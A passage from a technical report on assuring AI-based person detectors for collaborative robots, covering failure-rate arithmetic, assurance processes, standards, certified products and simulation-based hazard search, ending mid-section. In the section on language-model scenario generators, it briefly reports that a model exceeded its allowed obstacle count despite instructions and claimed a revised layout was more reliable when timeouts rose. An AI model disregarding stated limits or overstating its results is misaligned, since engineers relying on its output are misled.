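A robot that always stops before anyone can reach it can't hand over a tool or help carry a table. Limits on force and speed make many such tasks possible without a learned detector, but they don't suit a robot that has to handle heavy objects. Holding up a 15-kilogram bin takes about 147 newtons, more than the 140 that ISO's specification permits for clamping a hand. Quartz quotes Amit Goel, a senior director at NVIDIA, as saying that a cage or a stop at every obstacle is "not enough for a humanoid robot". NVIDIA sells an alternative, but he has a point, because such a robot needs some way to distinguish a person's hand from the bin it is lifting.

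A learned detector is hardest to avoid when a robot has to treat people and objects differently. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hall in which workers and driverless vehicles both pass a robot arm. The arm should keep working when a vehicle comes near, since a collision between the two would endanger nobody, but it must stop for a person. A scanner can't tell them apart. Radio tags could help by showing that a vehicle is there, but they can't rule out a person walking behind it.

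The risk to a person the detector misses depends on whether it can only add stops or can also cancel them. If it can only add stops to those that the scanner triggers, a missed person is no worse off than without the detector. For example, a camera that blocks a restart while anyone is still inside a fence adds protection against the kind of accident that killed the contractor in South Korea. But if the output "no person" cancels a stop that the scanner would otherwise have triggered, every missed person loses the scanner's protection. The detector is then part of the safety function, whatever the supplier calls it, and someone has to show how often it fails.

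### From a performance level to hours of testing

Level d, the usual requirement for safety functions on industrial robots, covers rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

The rule that gave three million failure-free hours for this level assumes that failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test must be so long that a machine failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

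e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For the upper limit of each level, this gives:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |

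A fleet of 500 robots running day and night would cut the time needed for level d to 250 days. But a single dangerous failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and a new version of the model arguably resets the count of hours to zero. Hours in which nobody comes near the robot also provide no evidence about whether it detects people.

Counting approaches is more informative. If people approach a robot 20 times an hour, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows one missed approach in 20 million. To show that the detector meets this rate, the tester needs 60 million approaches without a miss, which would take 19 years at one staged approach every ten seconds.

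Makers of conventional safety sensors calculate the dangerous failure rate from data on the sensors' parts instead of measuring it in operation. According to the company announcement *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System*, published by Vision Systems Design, the SR-1 monitoring system has a dangerous failure rate of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Confirming that rate in operation would take more than 17 million hours. Calculations of this kind don't cover cases where a neural network fails to detect someone even though nothing has broken.

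### Why accuracy per image says so little

A developer can easily measure how many people a detector misses in a set of test images. Kurzidem and colleagues did this with 2,520 images from their laboratory, in which they had labelled people 7,532 times. They chose difficult examples, including people who were partly hidden or completely covered by their clothing. The detector missed 1,897 of the labelled appearances, or about 25 per cent.

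Kurzidem and colleagues aimed for level b, less than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and considered reaching it by combining the results from successive images. If the chance of a miss is 0.2518 in each image and the images are statistically independent, the chance of nine misses in a row is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. This is below 10⁻⁵, and they conclude that nine images would meet the requirement, provided that the images are independent and the detector has no systematic errors.

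Even if they were independent, the comparison would mix two units, because the 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability per group of nine images and the limit is a rate per hour. At 30 images a second, an hour contains 12,000 such groups. Someone who stayed in view would go unnoticed for a whole group about once every 20 hours, which is nearly 5,000 times as often as level b allows. This estimate is pessimistic, because the test images were unusually hard, people aren't always near the arm, and a brief miss isn't always dangerous. But these reasons seem unlikely to account for a factor of 5,000. On the same assumptions, the detector would need groups of 15 images to meet the limit. Each group would take half a second, and in that time a walking person and an arm moving at one metre per second get 1.3 metres closer together.

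The bigger problem is that a detector's misses may not be independent from one image to the next. Suppose two detectors each miss 25 per cent of people in a test where people crouch a quarter of the time. One misses people at random, while the other misses everyone who crouches and no one else. Over nine images, the chance that the random detector misses a person in all nine falls to about four in a million. The other detector still misses about 25 per cent, because someone who is crouching in one image is almost certainly crouching in the next. A worker who crouches for ten seconds to tie a shoelace appears in 300 nearly identical images.

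The laboratory detector had weaknesses of this kind. Kurzidem and colleagues show a person tying a shoe and another mostly hidden behind a box, and they also list unusual clothing, such as a fire protection suit, as a cause. An assessor should therefore ask the developer to report, for each recorded approach, how far the person got before the detector responded, and to count how often that distance exceeded the allowance in the distance formula.

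### The AMLAS process

Since test results alone can't settle the matter, developers also have to justify how they specified, trained and checked the model. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, organises this work into six stages. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the safety case. For a detector that stops an arm, the stages would look roughly like this:

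1. In safety assurance scoping, the team starts from the hazards of the whole machine and works out how much of the protection depends on the detector, and in what setting. If a scanner already covers the legs, the detector may only have to find hands.
2. In the requirements stage, the team turns that role into measurable demands on performance and robustness, such as finding any visible forearm within 0.2 seconds at all light levels in the hall.
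3. In data management, the team specifies and collects images that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It keeps data for development, for internal tests and for final verification apart.
4. In model learning, the developers choose and train a model, record the reasons for their choices, and use the internal test data to check whether it meets the requirements.
5. In model verification, people who are independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have not seen. They may also use mathematical proofs where the requirement is precise enough.
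6. In model deployment, the team installs the model on the real machine, checks that the whole system still meets its safety requirements, and plans how to notice and tolerate the model's errors.

The requirements stage is probably the hardest. Kurzidem and colleagues followed a similar lifecycle from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. They started from the requirement that a forceful collision between arm and worker be improbable, and derived from it a "sufficiently low" rate of missed people. They could not set a definite figure for the model at the outset, so they recommend repeating the cycle and, if necessary, renegotiating the requirement. That is realistic, but an assessor should check that the team didn't just loosen the requirement until the model passed.

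Incomplete data is another weak point. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) write that no practical test set can cover every real situation, and they suggest measuring how well the images cover combinations of conditions. Suppose a team lists ten features, such as light, posture and clothing, each with four possible values. There are more than a million complete combinations but only 720 pairs of values from different features, so the team can include every pair. Even then, the test set may not show anyone crouching and carrying a box in dim light. It also can't cover a feature that nobody listed. Sahu and Carlan want new test images to expose failures, so a fall in measured performance suggests that the additions were useful. The team can also use a simulator to search for more failures.

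AMLAS makes gaps easier to find because every claim needs evidence. It does not set an acceptable number of misses or convert misses into a performance level. A team with weak requirements could complete all six stages and produce a tidy but inadequate argument. Hawkins and colleagues wrote the process mainly for models that finish their training before use, so it does not fit a classifier like CORAL's.

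### Guidance on AI and standards for sensors

The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. The detector that distinguishes people from vehicles is AI inside the safety function, while the scanner beside a learned controller is conventional protection.

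The report also sorts AI technology by how well existing methods can deal with it. In Class I, engineers can apply the existing safety standards as they are. In Class II, they can't, but they can identify the properties the component needs and find methods to support them. In Class III, no such methods are known. A person detector based on a deep neural network would belong in Class II at best. This classification helps a team explain why it needs extra evidence, but the report contains no pass mark. The certification company Nemko also points out that the report is guidance, not binding requirements.

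Its successor, TS 22440, is supposed to add requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists processes, methods, techniques and architectures among the subjects of Part 1. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Kurzidem and colleagues called TS 22440 the most promising of the coming standards but said that nobody could use it yet. NVIDIA says that it leads work on the document, and Agility Robotics contributes to it. Buyers should know that both companies are helping to write a standard for their own products, though this is common.

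Other standards deal with the sensors. The IEC 61496 series covers established devices such as light curtains and laser scanners, and includes tests with objects of a set size. IEC 62998-1 covers sensors for which no suitable product standard exists. Its scope, published by BSI, includes sensors that distinguish people, or parts of their bodies, from other objects. The standard also requires attention to the surroundings. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes a scanner made by SICK and certified under IEC 62998-1 for outdoor use, where sensors have to work in fog, rain and snow.

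Test objects work better for conventional sensors than for learned ones. A light curtain responds to anything opaque, so a rod that blocks the beam is a good substitute for an arm. A neural network responds to patterns learned from its training images, so it may recognise a dummy but miss a person in a fire suit. DGUV (2026), a German test principle for camera systems that recognise people by their shape, refers to the standard for the pedestrian dummies used in car testing. Tests with these dummies give buyers a common minimum and let them compare products, but they are much weaker evidence that a system will detect people in postures and clothing the dummies don't represent.

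### Backup sensors and runtime checks

A second sensor can catch people whom the first one misses, especially if it works on a different physical principle. For example, an ultrasonic sensor works in the dark, but a camera needs light. Suppose a camera-based detector and an ultrasonic sensor each miss one approach in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss the same approach once in a million. But if 5 per cent of the misses have a shared cause, such as a stack of crates that blocks both light and sound, they both miss about one approach in 20,000, or 50 times as many. The assessor therefore needs evidence about shared causes, because testing each sensor separately can't provide it.

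Backup is also difficult when the robot has to ignore some objects. An ultrasonic sensor can confirm that something is there, but not that it is a pallet. Kurzidem and colleagues back up their neural network with conventional software that detects motion, which they chose partly to find people in unusual poses. But if motion alone can stop the arm, every passing vehicle will stop it. If the network can overrule the motion detector by labelling a moving object a vehicle, the arm may not stop for a person the network mistakes for one. The motion detector may also miss someone who hardly moves, such as a person kneeling to tie a shoe. The three ceiling cameras in the researchers' laboratory are a simpler improvement, because a person hidden from one camera by a box may be visible to another, although all three views go through the same kind of detector.

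Runtime monitors check for input that differs from the training data, such as images of a hall that has become much darker. If a monitor finds such input, the system stops relying on the detector and slows the robot or switches back to a conventional sensor. Sahu and Carlan recommend these monitors as a last filter for situations that testing didn't cover. They measure the remaining risk by the cases that pass the monitor and still lead to failures.

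Even in an ordinary scene, such as a worker crouching in normal light, the detector can miss the person and the monitor may not flag the input as unusual. The monitor is also statistical and makes errors of its own, so it needs its own tests. If the team makes it more sensitive, it will catch more unusual input but also cause more needless stops, and avoiding those was one reason for using a learned detector.

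### Products in 2026

At least one AI-based sensor has a functional safety certificate. *Safer industry thanks to AI* (Invanta, 2025) announced that NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that stops a machine or keeps it from starting when someone is in a danger zone, had reached safety integrity level (SIL) 1 under EN 61508. The Czech company calls it the first camera sensor of its kind in the world to reach that level, and Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier. SIL 1 covers 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Its upper limit is ten times that of performance level d, so a factory that needs level d can't rely on NeuraSafe alone. The announcement doesn't include how often the sensor misses people or the range of light, clothing and posture in which it works, and a buyer would need both.

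Buyers have to read such announcements carefully, as two other products show. The German manufacturer LUIS says its AI camera for construction and farm machines passed two German test principles in March 2025, but doesn't mention a SIL or a performance level. Werner's *Safety Certification for Fenceless, High-Speed Industrial Robot* reports that the MR-1 arm from Mantis Robotics is certified under ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1 and uses what the company calls "Physical AI". A buyer can't tell from that label whether a learned component decides when the arm stops.

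Conventional sensors are improving too. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* reports that an ultrasonic sensor from Norway's Sonair reached SIL 2 and level d in June 2026. The certifier exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates random hardware failures separately from the quality of the design process, which is meant to prevent systematic errors. Systematic errors cause most of the difficulty with a learned detector.

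NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, launched in June 2026, combines the IGX Thor computer, safety software, and a design for guiding robots with cameras mounted around a building. NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift that loads lorry trailers. The forklift's own sensors mistake the trailer walls and the cargo for obstacles, so it creeps or stops. Halos mutes those sensors while the forklift is inside the trailer and the building's cameras show nobody in the loading area, and switches them back on when a worker enters. It also switches them back on if a monitor detects blocked cameras, lost connections or unfamiliar images. According to NVIDIA, TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept, which is less than certifying a finished installation.

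This design mutes the forklift's sensors when the learned detector finds no one in the loading area, so a worker it misses loses that protection. NVIDIA runs the final decision on a part of the chip that is isolated from the AI computing and that it describes as capable of SIL 3. This makes the chip very likely to carry out its instructions correctly, but it does not protect a worker whom the neural network has overlooked. The software that merges the camera reports also drops late ones and requires high confidence before it passes a report on. Those rules prevent false alarms, but they could also suppress a genuine report that someone has walked in. Developers can change the rules, and an assessor should check that a late or doubtful report of a person switches the forklift's sensors back on.

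Agility plans to run its own person detection for Digit 5 on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer inside the robot. The company says it wants to measure its AI models' performance, find the causes of their failures, and monitor deployed robots for new conditions and declining performance. These are sensible aims, but *Built for the Real World* gives no miss rate or response time. Quartz reports that Digit will go through NVIDIA's inspection lab before Agility seeks certification from a third party. The lab is accredited, but it belongs to the computer's supplier, and NVIDIA says customers save time because they don't need a new evaluation of the platform from scratch. The outside certifier will still have to judge how often Digit misses someone kneeling in a warehouse aisle, because an assessment of the computer can't measure that.

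## Searching in simulation for situations that cause harm

A detector that misses a kneeling worker is dangerous only if the robot then moves towards them and doesn't stop in time. Testing the detector on stored photographs can show how often it misses kneeling people, but not what the robot does next. To find that out, engineers run the detector, the controller and the arm together, usually in a simulator, and search for situations in which the arm comes too close to a simulated person.

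### Why stored images are not enough

In offline testing, an engineer gives the model stored images and compares its answers with the correct ones. In closed-loop testing, the model's output moves the arm, and the arm's new position changes the next image. (Research papers also call this online testing, which is unrelated to online learning.) For example, the model may correctly report a hand on the left, and the arm may then swing right and block the camera's view of that hand. Stored images can't reproduce this, because the model's answer to one image has no effect on the next. Adigun and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which offline tests were less effective than closed-loop tests at revealing safety violations.

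A search for workplace hazards varies domain features rather than the pixels of an image. Many tests of neural networks do alter pixels, either at random or by calculating a small change that makes the network give a wrong answer (an adversarial perturbation). The factory's camera would hardly ever take such a picture, so a failure gives the engineers nothing to change in the workplace. These tests are more relevant to security, because an attacker who has broken into the camera's software could alter every image.

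### The search procedure

Adigun and colleagues set up their tests in CoppeliaSim, a robot simulator. The scene contains an arm with a gripper, a conveyor belt carrying objects, an operator, and a camera that feeds a neural network trained to detect the objects and the operator's hands. The situations to test come from the RiskML model of the cell. The procedure then has six steps:

1. The engineers choose the domain features and give each one a range. Besides light and speed, these can include the colour of the background and the position of the camera.
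2. They simulate the person, the robot and the belt with one set of values.
3. They record the smallest distance between the person and the arm, and their relative speed.
4. A search algorithm uses these measurements to choose values for the next run that are more likely to cause a violation.
5. Software labels each run compliant or non-compliant, depending on whether the person and the arm came closer than the protective distance.
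6. A standard program fits a decision tree to the labelled runs, and the engineers read rules from it.

The search algorithm needs the hand's distance from the protective zone as well as the label. Suppose the hand stays 50 centimetres outside the zone in one run, 30 in another and 5 in a third. All three runs are labelled compliant, so the algorithm needs the distances to tell that it should next try values close to those of the third run.

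A decision tree sorts the runs by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the light level was below 100. The program picks questions that separate the violations from the compliant runs as cleanly as possible. An engineer can follow the answers down to a group of mostly violations and write those answers out as a rule. In the tree that Adigun and colleagues published, a light level below 100 almost always led to a violation, so they suggest guaranteeing enough light in the workspace. The tree also contained a rule for violations in better light, for which they suggest retraining the network with images made to match the rule.

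### A faster belt and a partly hidden hand

In another published example, the operator and the arm worked safely together while the belt ran at 0.1 metres per second. When the belt's speed rose to 0.5 metres per second, the arm also moved faster and its protective zone grew. The arm's movements no longer matched the timing of the objects, and the last object fell off the end of the belt. The operator's left hand was very close to the arm and partly outside the camera's view, and the simulator recorded a violation.

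Adigun and colleagues attribute the violation to the belt speed. On a belt one metre long, an object that used to take ten seconds to pass now takes two, so the arm has to move faster. In the earlier calculation with a laser scanner, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second needed a protective distance of 0.47 metres, and one moving at 1 metre per second needed 1.05 metres. A hand resting 0.6 metres away would be outside the protective distance for the slower arm but well inside it for the faster one. A faster belt can therefore cause a violation even if the detector works perfectly.

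The partly hidden hand may also have contributed, but one run isn't enough to tell how much. The engineers could repeat the run but give the controller the hand's true position, which the simulator always has, instead of the network's estimate. If the violation still occurs, retraining the network won't prevent it, and they have to slow the belt or change the layout. If the violation disappears, they should move the camera or add another.

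### The 2023 comparison of search algorithms

Testers can choose among many search algorithms. Adigun, Huck and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis for ML-enabled Critical Systems*, compared four of them on a simulated collaborative robot:

- Random search picks every set of values by chance and served as the baseline.
- A genetic algorithm keeps a group of promising situations, combines their values and makes small random changes.
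- An evolutionary strategy also keeps the best situations, but relies mainly on random changes to them.
- Simulated annealing changes one situation step by step. Early on it sometimes accepts a step that makes the situation safer, so that it doesn't get stuck, and later it does so less and less.

Each algorithm had 20 runs of 400 simulated situations each, for a total of 8,000 per algorithm. According to Felderer's 2024 slides, all three guided algorithms found more failures than random search, and the genetic algorithm found the most.

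The number of failures can be misleading. Fifty failures with four different causes would give engineers more to fix than 200 that all come from a fast arm meeting a fast hand. The researchers therefore grouped similar failures into clusters. The evolutionary strategy and simulated annealing produced more clusters than the genetic algorithm, even though they found fewer failures. This is probably because a genetic algorithm keeps recombining the failures it has already found, so the new ones resemble the old.

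To check that the clusters differed, the researchers used LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a result. For every failure, they ranked the features by importance. They then measured the distance between two rankings by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, and scaled the count to lie between 0 (identical rankings) and 1. With seven features, swapping two neighbours takes two replacements, which gives a distance of 2/7, or about 0.29. The median distance was around 0.25 within clusters, where the explanations were nearly the same, and 0.65 between clusters, where they mostly differed.

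The researchers also ranked the features across all the tests using a related method, SHAP. Robot speed was the most important, followed by the person's speed, the robot's waiting time and the person's waiting time. Three settings for diffuse light generally mattered least. Felderer concludes that the vision component copes fairly well with changes in lighting. The replication package (2023) contains the simulated scene, the control scripts and the results of every test, so other researchers can check the ranking.

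### Why darkness mattered in one analysis but not the other

The 2021 decision tree attributed violations to darkness, while light came last in the 2023 ranking. Both results can be correct, because a tree can isolate a small group of very dangerous runs, whereas the ranking averages over all runs. Suppose the light level varies evenly between 0 and 10,000, and the detector fails completely below 100. About four runs in 400 would be that dark. A tree can separate those four with a single light threshold, but they hardly affect the average importance of light.

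The search range also matters. If the detector fails only below 100 lux, a search from 100 to 10,000 lux, the range Adigun and colleagues suggested, would miss the failure. The two analyses also represented light differently, one as a single brightness value and the other as three simulator settings. Felderer's conclusion about lighting therefore holds only for the conditions searched.

The ranking also favored robot speed, because a faster arm has a larger protective zone and relative speed was one of the two measurements used in the search. The ranking is still useful for deciding what to limit first, but an assessor shouldn't use it to drop a requirement for minimum lighting. The assessor could easily test that requirement directly by fixing the speeds and dimming the light until the detector fails.

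### Searching over what people do

In the 2023 experiment, the features describing the person were speed and waiting time. Real workers also skip steps, do them in the wrong order and put things in the wrong place. These mistakes matter far more in a shared workspace than around a fenced-off robot, where they seldom bring the worker within reach of the arm.

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) searches for such mistakes in a simulated cell with a worker, a fixed robot and a driverless vehicle. The worker is supposed to walk to a store, pick up a part, wait for the vehicle to pass, walk back, put the part down and wait again. With four possible actions and six steps, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Many are impossible, since nobody can put down a part they haven't picked up. Removing those leaves 266. Each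 sequence can also vary in walking speed and in where the worker places the part.

The search first tries sequences that are close to the correct one, because a worker is more likely to make one mistake than four. It then takes the riskiest sequences and adjusts the speed and the position of the part to make them worse. The risk score r depends on the robot's speed, its distance d from the worker, and the contact force F compared with the permitted force F_max:

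- r = 0 if the robot is slower than 0.25 metres per second
- r = e^(−d) if it is faster but not touching the worker
- r = 1 + F/F_max if it is faster and touching the worker

The score is 0.37 at a distance of one metre and 0.90 at ten centimetres. The researchers counted a behaviour as hazardous if its score exceeded 1.7, which means a collision at more than 70 per cent of the permitted force. They deliberately built safety flaws into the cell and repeated each search ten times. One version of the search always took the riskiest sequences first, while another chose sequences at random but favoured the risky ones.

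| Search method | Average hazardous behaviours found in 500 simulations | In 300 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.7 | 17.2 |
| Riskiest sequences first | 34.0 | 16.9 |
| Random, favouring risky sequences | 23.7 | 11.9 |

Searching the riskiest situations first found 27 per cent more hazards than random search in 500 simulations, but had no advantage in 300. The hazards it found in 300 simulations involved fewer mistakes by the worker, however, so they were probably more realistic. Guided search is therefore not always worth the effort, and testers should compare it with random search in their own cell. The risk score also treats a slow robot as harmless, so the search, like the RiskML model, misses cases where a slow robot traps a worker.

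*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes a more aggressive approach, in which a simulated person receives rewards for risky behaviour and learns to provoke unsafe situations. The researchers tried it on six industrial workplaces.

The more detailed a simulation is, the harder it is for a computer to search completely. Huck (2024), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, tried to get around this by starting with a simple model that includes the order of events but not their timing. Software extracts every sequence of actions that the simple model flags as dangerous, and a detailed simulation then tests each one. In one scenario, this reduced 366 possible sequences to 83, and the simulation confirmed 45 of them as dangerous. After Huck added a light curtain to the cell, the simple model still flagged all 83, because it couldn't represent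 whether the robot would stop in time, but the simulation confirmed only 13.

The simple model was meant to err on the side of caution, but it missed some hazards that simulation alone had found. In one, a worker reaching for a part pressed the robot's start button with an elbow. The simple model missed this because it didn't include the worker's elbows, as the simulation did.

Huck and colleagues assume that the robot always reacts the same way to the same behaviour, because industrial robots usually follow a fixed program. But a trained detector may react differently to the same reach when the light changes. For a collaborative AI system, testers therefore need to search over combinations of workers' mistakes and surrounding conditions. Trying the 266 sequences at five light levels and five belt speeds would take 6,650 simulations, without varying walking speed or the position of the part.

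### Coverage, sensor faults and language models

A search guided towards the highest risk can leave whole areas untested. Lesage and Alexander's SASSI, which the University of York's cobot project used, relies on situation coverage instead. Testers divide the possible situations into types and keep track of which types they have tried. For example, four worker positions, three tasks and three light levels give 36 combinations. A guided search might spend nearly all its runs on two of these, and a coverage table would show which ones it had missed. But full coverage only means that testers have tried every type on their list, perhaps once each. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy reports that the project later worked with the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, to move its methods towards industrial use.

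Other researchers introduce faults on purpose to see whether the faults endanger anyone. In *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot arm that drills or welds with a person's hands near the workpiece. In each trial, they falsified the readings from the position sensor in one of the arm's seven joints. They counted a violation whenever the tool came within 0.2 metres of the centre of a hand.

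Each task had 50 trials with a constant error in the joint sensor's reading and 50 with random noise. The constant error led to 1,402 recorded violations in welding and 1,092 in drilling, and the noise led to none. With a constant error, the arm often accelerated unexpectedly towards the hands. With noise, the software usually couldn't plan a path until the noise stopped, so the arm waited or skipped a step. The violation counts refer to moments in the recordings, not separate accidents, so one close approach can add many. The absence of violations in 100 noise trials is still compatible with violations in up to about 3 per cent of such trials. A faulty joint sensor can affect any robot, with or without learned components.

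Language models can now write test situations as well. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use one model to propose a layout of obstacles for a simulated mobile robot and a second to criticise it. After each simulation, the first model either varies a layout that caused trouble or tries something new. The researchers generated 512 layouts this way and ran each one 50 times. The robot failed more often and had more collisions in these layouts than in randomly generated ones, but these layouts covered fewer of the possibilities. The model usually used the maximum number of obstacles allowed and sometimes exceeded it, despite clear instructions.

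The model also describes each layout in words, which helps engineers see what the failures have in common. For example, two of the three worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. But the descriptions need checking. One included the claim that a revised layout would be more reliable and cause fewer crashes. Total collisions across the 50 repetitions fell from 144 to 89, but the number of repetitions in which the robot ran out of time rose from 2 to 15.

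All the obstacles in that study were stationary, and none was a person. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) comes closer to a shared workspace because it proposes using a model that interprets images to generate human behaviour suited to the surroundings. People behave differently in a narrow aisle than in an open hall, so a test that ignores the setting may be unrealistic. The paper still describes simulating realistic human behaviour as a significant challenge.

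### From simulated failures to the real cell

Huck and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find violations but can't guarantee safety. A guided search also can't measure how often violations will occur, because it concentrates on dangerous situations. If half its runs take place in near darkness, and the factory is that dark for one hour a year, the share of failures in the search is far higher than in the factory. Adigun and colleagues want to use decision trees to estimate how likely a violation is, but a tree built from a guided search can estimate this only for the mix of situations in that search.

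Testers can reply that finding a dangerous situation is useful even if nobody knows how rare it is, because they can then remove it. They can also estimate a rate separately by drawing situations at random in the proportions expected at the factory. If 8,000 such situations produced no violation, the usual statistical rule would support a claim that fewer than about one in 2,700 lead to a violation. That is far weaker than the limit of one missed approach in 20 million that performance level d set in the earlier example. But simulation can run many more trials than physical testing. The 60 million approaches in that example would take 19 years to stage, but less than 17 hours on 1,000 computers that each simulate one approach per second. The claim would then depend almost entirely on how well the simulation matches the factory.

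Simulated people are a weak point of these searches. In the 2021 study by Huck and colleagues, the simulated worker couldn't stray from the planned walking path, and they warn that real hazards may not appear if the model is too simple. A simulated person doesn't have to be lifelike to reveal the worst case, as long as it can do everything dangerous that a real person might. But a simulated person with that much freedom will also do things that no worker would, and someone has to sort out the false alarms.

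The simulated robot and camera can be inaccurate too. Real brakes may respond later than simulated ones, and real images contain glare and dirt that the simulator leaves out. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which even a crude simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation software. But a crude simulation is much more useful for finding faults than for supporting a claim that none remain.

Engineers therefore have to compare the simulation with the real machine. Felderer describes an aircraft project at the German Aerospace Center that checked its simulations against actual production and tests. For a robot cell, the engineers could first check that the detector treats an artificial hand like a real one, then use it to recreate 20 of the simulated violations and measure how close the arm comes. If 18 of the 20 also occur in the real cell, the simulator raises few false alarms. The engineers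 should also recreate situations that the simulator classifies as safe, since a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm. Even if a hundred of these produce no violation, the simulator could still be wrong about 3 per cent of the situations it classifies as safe. If one produces a violation, the engineers have to find out what the simulator left out, correct the simulator and repeat the search.

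## Approving a system that keeps learning or takes open-ended instructions

Even a simulation that matches the real cell perfectly covers only the version of the system the engineers tested. The classifier in the Bolzano sorting cell changes with every example it learns from. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can do something untested without changing, because someone may ask for a task nobody has tried.

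Both problems also occur in fenced-off systems, but in a shared workspace the first person to encounter the new behaviour may be within the machine's reach. In the sorting cell, that person also supplies the examples that change the behaviour.

### When the arm acts and when it asks

The arm sorts an object on its own if the classifier's highest probability reaches the threshold K, which is about 0.38 for three boxes under Rimawi's formula. The arm can therefore act on a choice that is more likely wrong than right by the classifier's estimate.

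Three probabilities that add up to one can't all be below a third, so the highest is always between 0.33 and 1, and the arm asks for help only when it is in the bottom 7.5 per cent of that range. With ten boxes, the formula gives a K of 0.105, so the arm could act on a choice that the classifier rates as almost 90 per cent likely to be wrong.

Another way to set K is to compare costs. Let A be the cost of interrupting the worker and W the cost of a wrong movement. If the classifier's probability p is accurate, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, so the arm should act only if

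(1 − p)W < A, which means p > 1 − A/W

A threshold of K = 0.38 is appropriate if a wrong movement is only 1.6 times as bad as a request for help. That ratio is plausible if the worst result is a block in the wrong box. If a wrong movement could hit someone's hand, and the assessor judged it 20 times as bad as a request for help, K would have to be 0.95.

Rimawi and Todescato chose their value by trial. At 0.33, two boxes sometimes had almost the same probability. At 0.50, the classifier needed longer training before the arm worked steadily, so they settled on 0.40. Longer training means more work for the person who supplies the examples, but it is unrelated to how badly a wrong movement could hurt someone.

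A higher threshold would help only if the probabilities were accurate. A classifier can give a probability of 0.99 to the wrong box when the image is unlike anything in its training. An assessor can check the probabilities by collecting the objects that the classifier scored at about 0.9 and counting whether about nine in ten belonged in the chosen box. The assessor should repeat the count with a lamp out, because the probabilities may be accurate in good light and far too high in dimmer light.

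The threshold also affects what the classifier learns. The worker mostly labels objects that the classifier is unsure about, so a confident mistake goes uncorrected unless the worker notices it and steps in. In a related virtual reality experiment, reported in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), participants gave feedback on how a robot moved around them, either when the system asked or whenever they chose. The feedback they volunteered better reflected how safe they felt. A cell that learns mainly by asking may therefore miss some of what bothers the worker.

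Evidence on this kind of learning is still limited. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 publications on robots that learn from human feedback and found 20 that measured effects on both the robot and the person. Ten of those were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants, and only one study measured how safe people felt.

### What happened when the lights went out

Rimawi and Todescato tracked the cell through a lamp failure with what they call the autonomous classification ratio, the share of the last five objects that the arm sorted alone.

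Their experiment ran for 208 objects. The first steady period began when the ratio reached 1 and lasted for 34 objects. The lowest ratio in that period, 0.40, became the standard for acceptable performance. This standard is separate from K, which applies to a single object. The researchers then switched off the lamps above the belt, and the ratio fell to zero. It was below the standard for 23 of the 82 objects in the disrupted period.

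The standard requires the arm to sort only two objects in five, so the cell met it 72 per cent of the time even though the worker had to classify 44 of the 82 objects. When the researchers switched the lamps back on, the ratio dropped again and recovered only after the classifier had relearned from the worker.

The second drop is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that trains on new data loses what it learned earlier. The classifier has a single set of weights, and each example from the dark cell shifted them towards values that work in the dark. By the time the lamps came back on, the classifier no longer recognised normally lit blocks well.

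After the repair, the cell behaves differently, and the worker has good reason to expect the old behaviour. An inspector with an ordinary checklist would find nothing wrong, because the cell still has the same lamps, blocks and program as on the day of the original tests.

### Software that helps the cell recover

In his thesis, Rimawi tested whether additional software could help the cell through such a disruption. For each object, the software chooses whether the arm or the worker should act. One version calculates a weighted score from the classifier's confidence, the time each action takes, its carbon emissions and the demand on the worker. A second treats the choice as a game between one player that favours speed and another that favours low emissions. The third uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that earn a high reward.

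Rimawi ran the real cell once with each version and once with only its own threshold rule:

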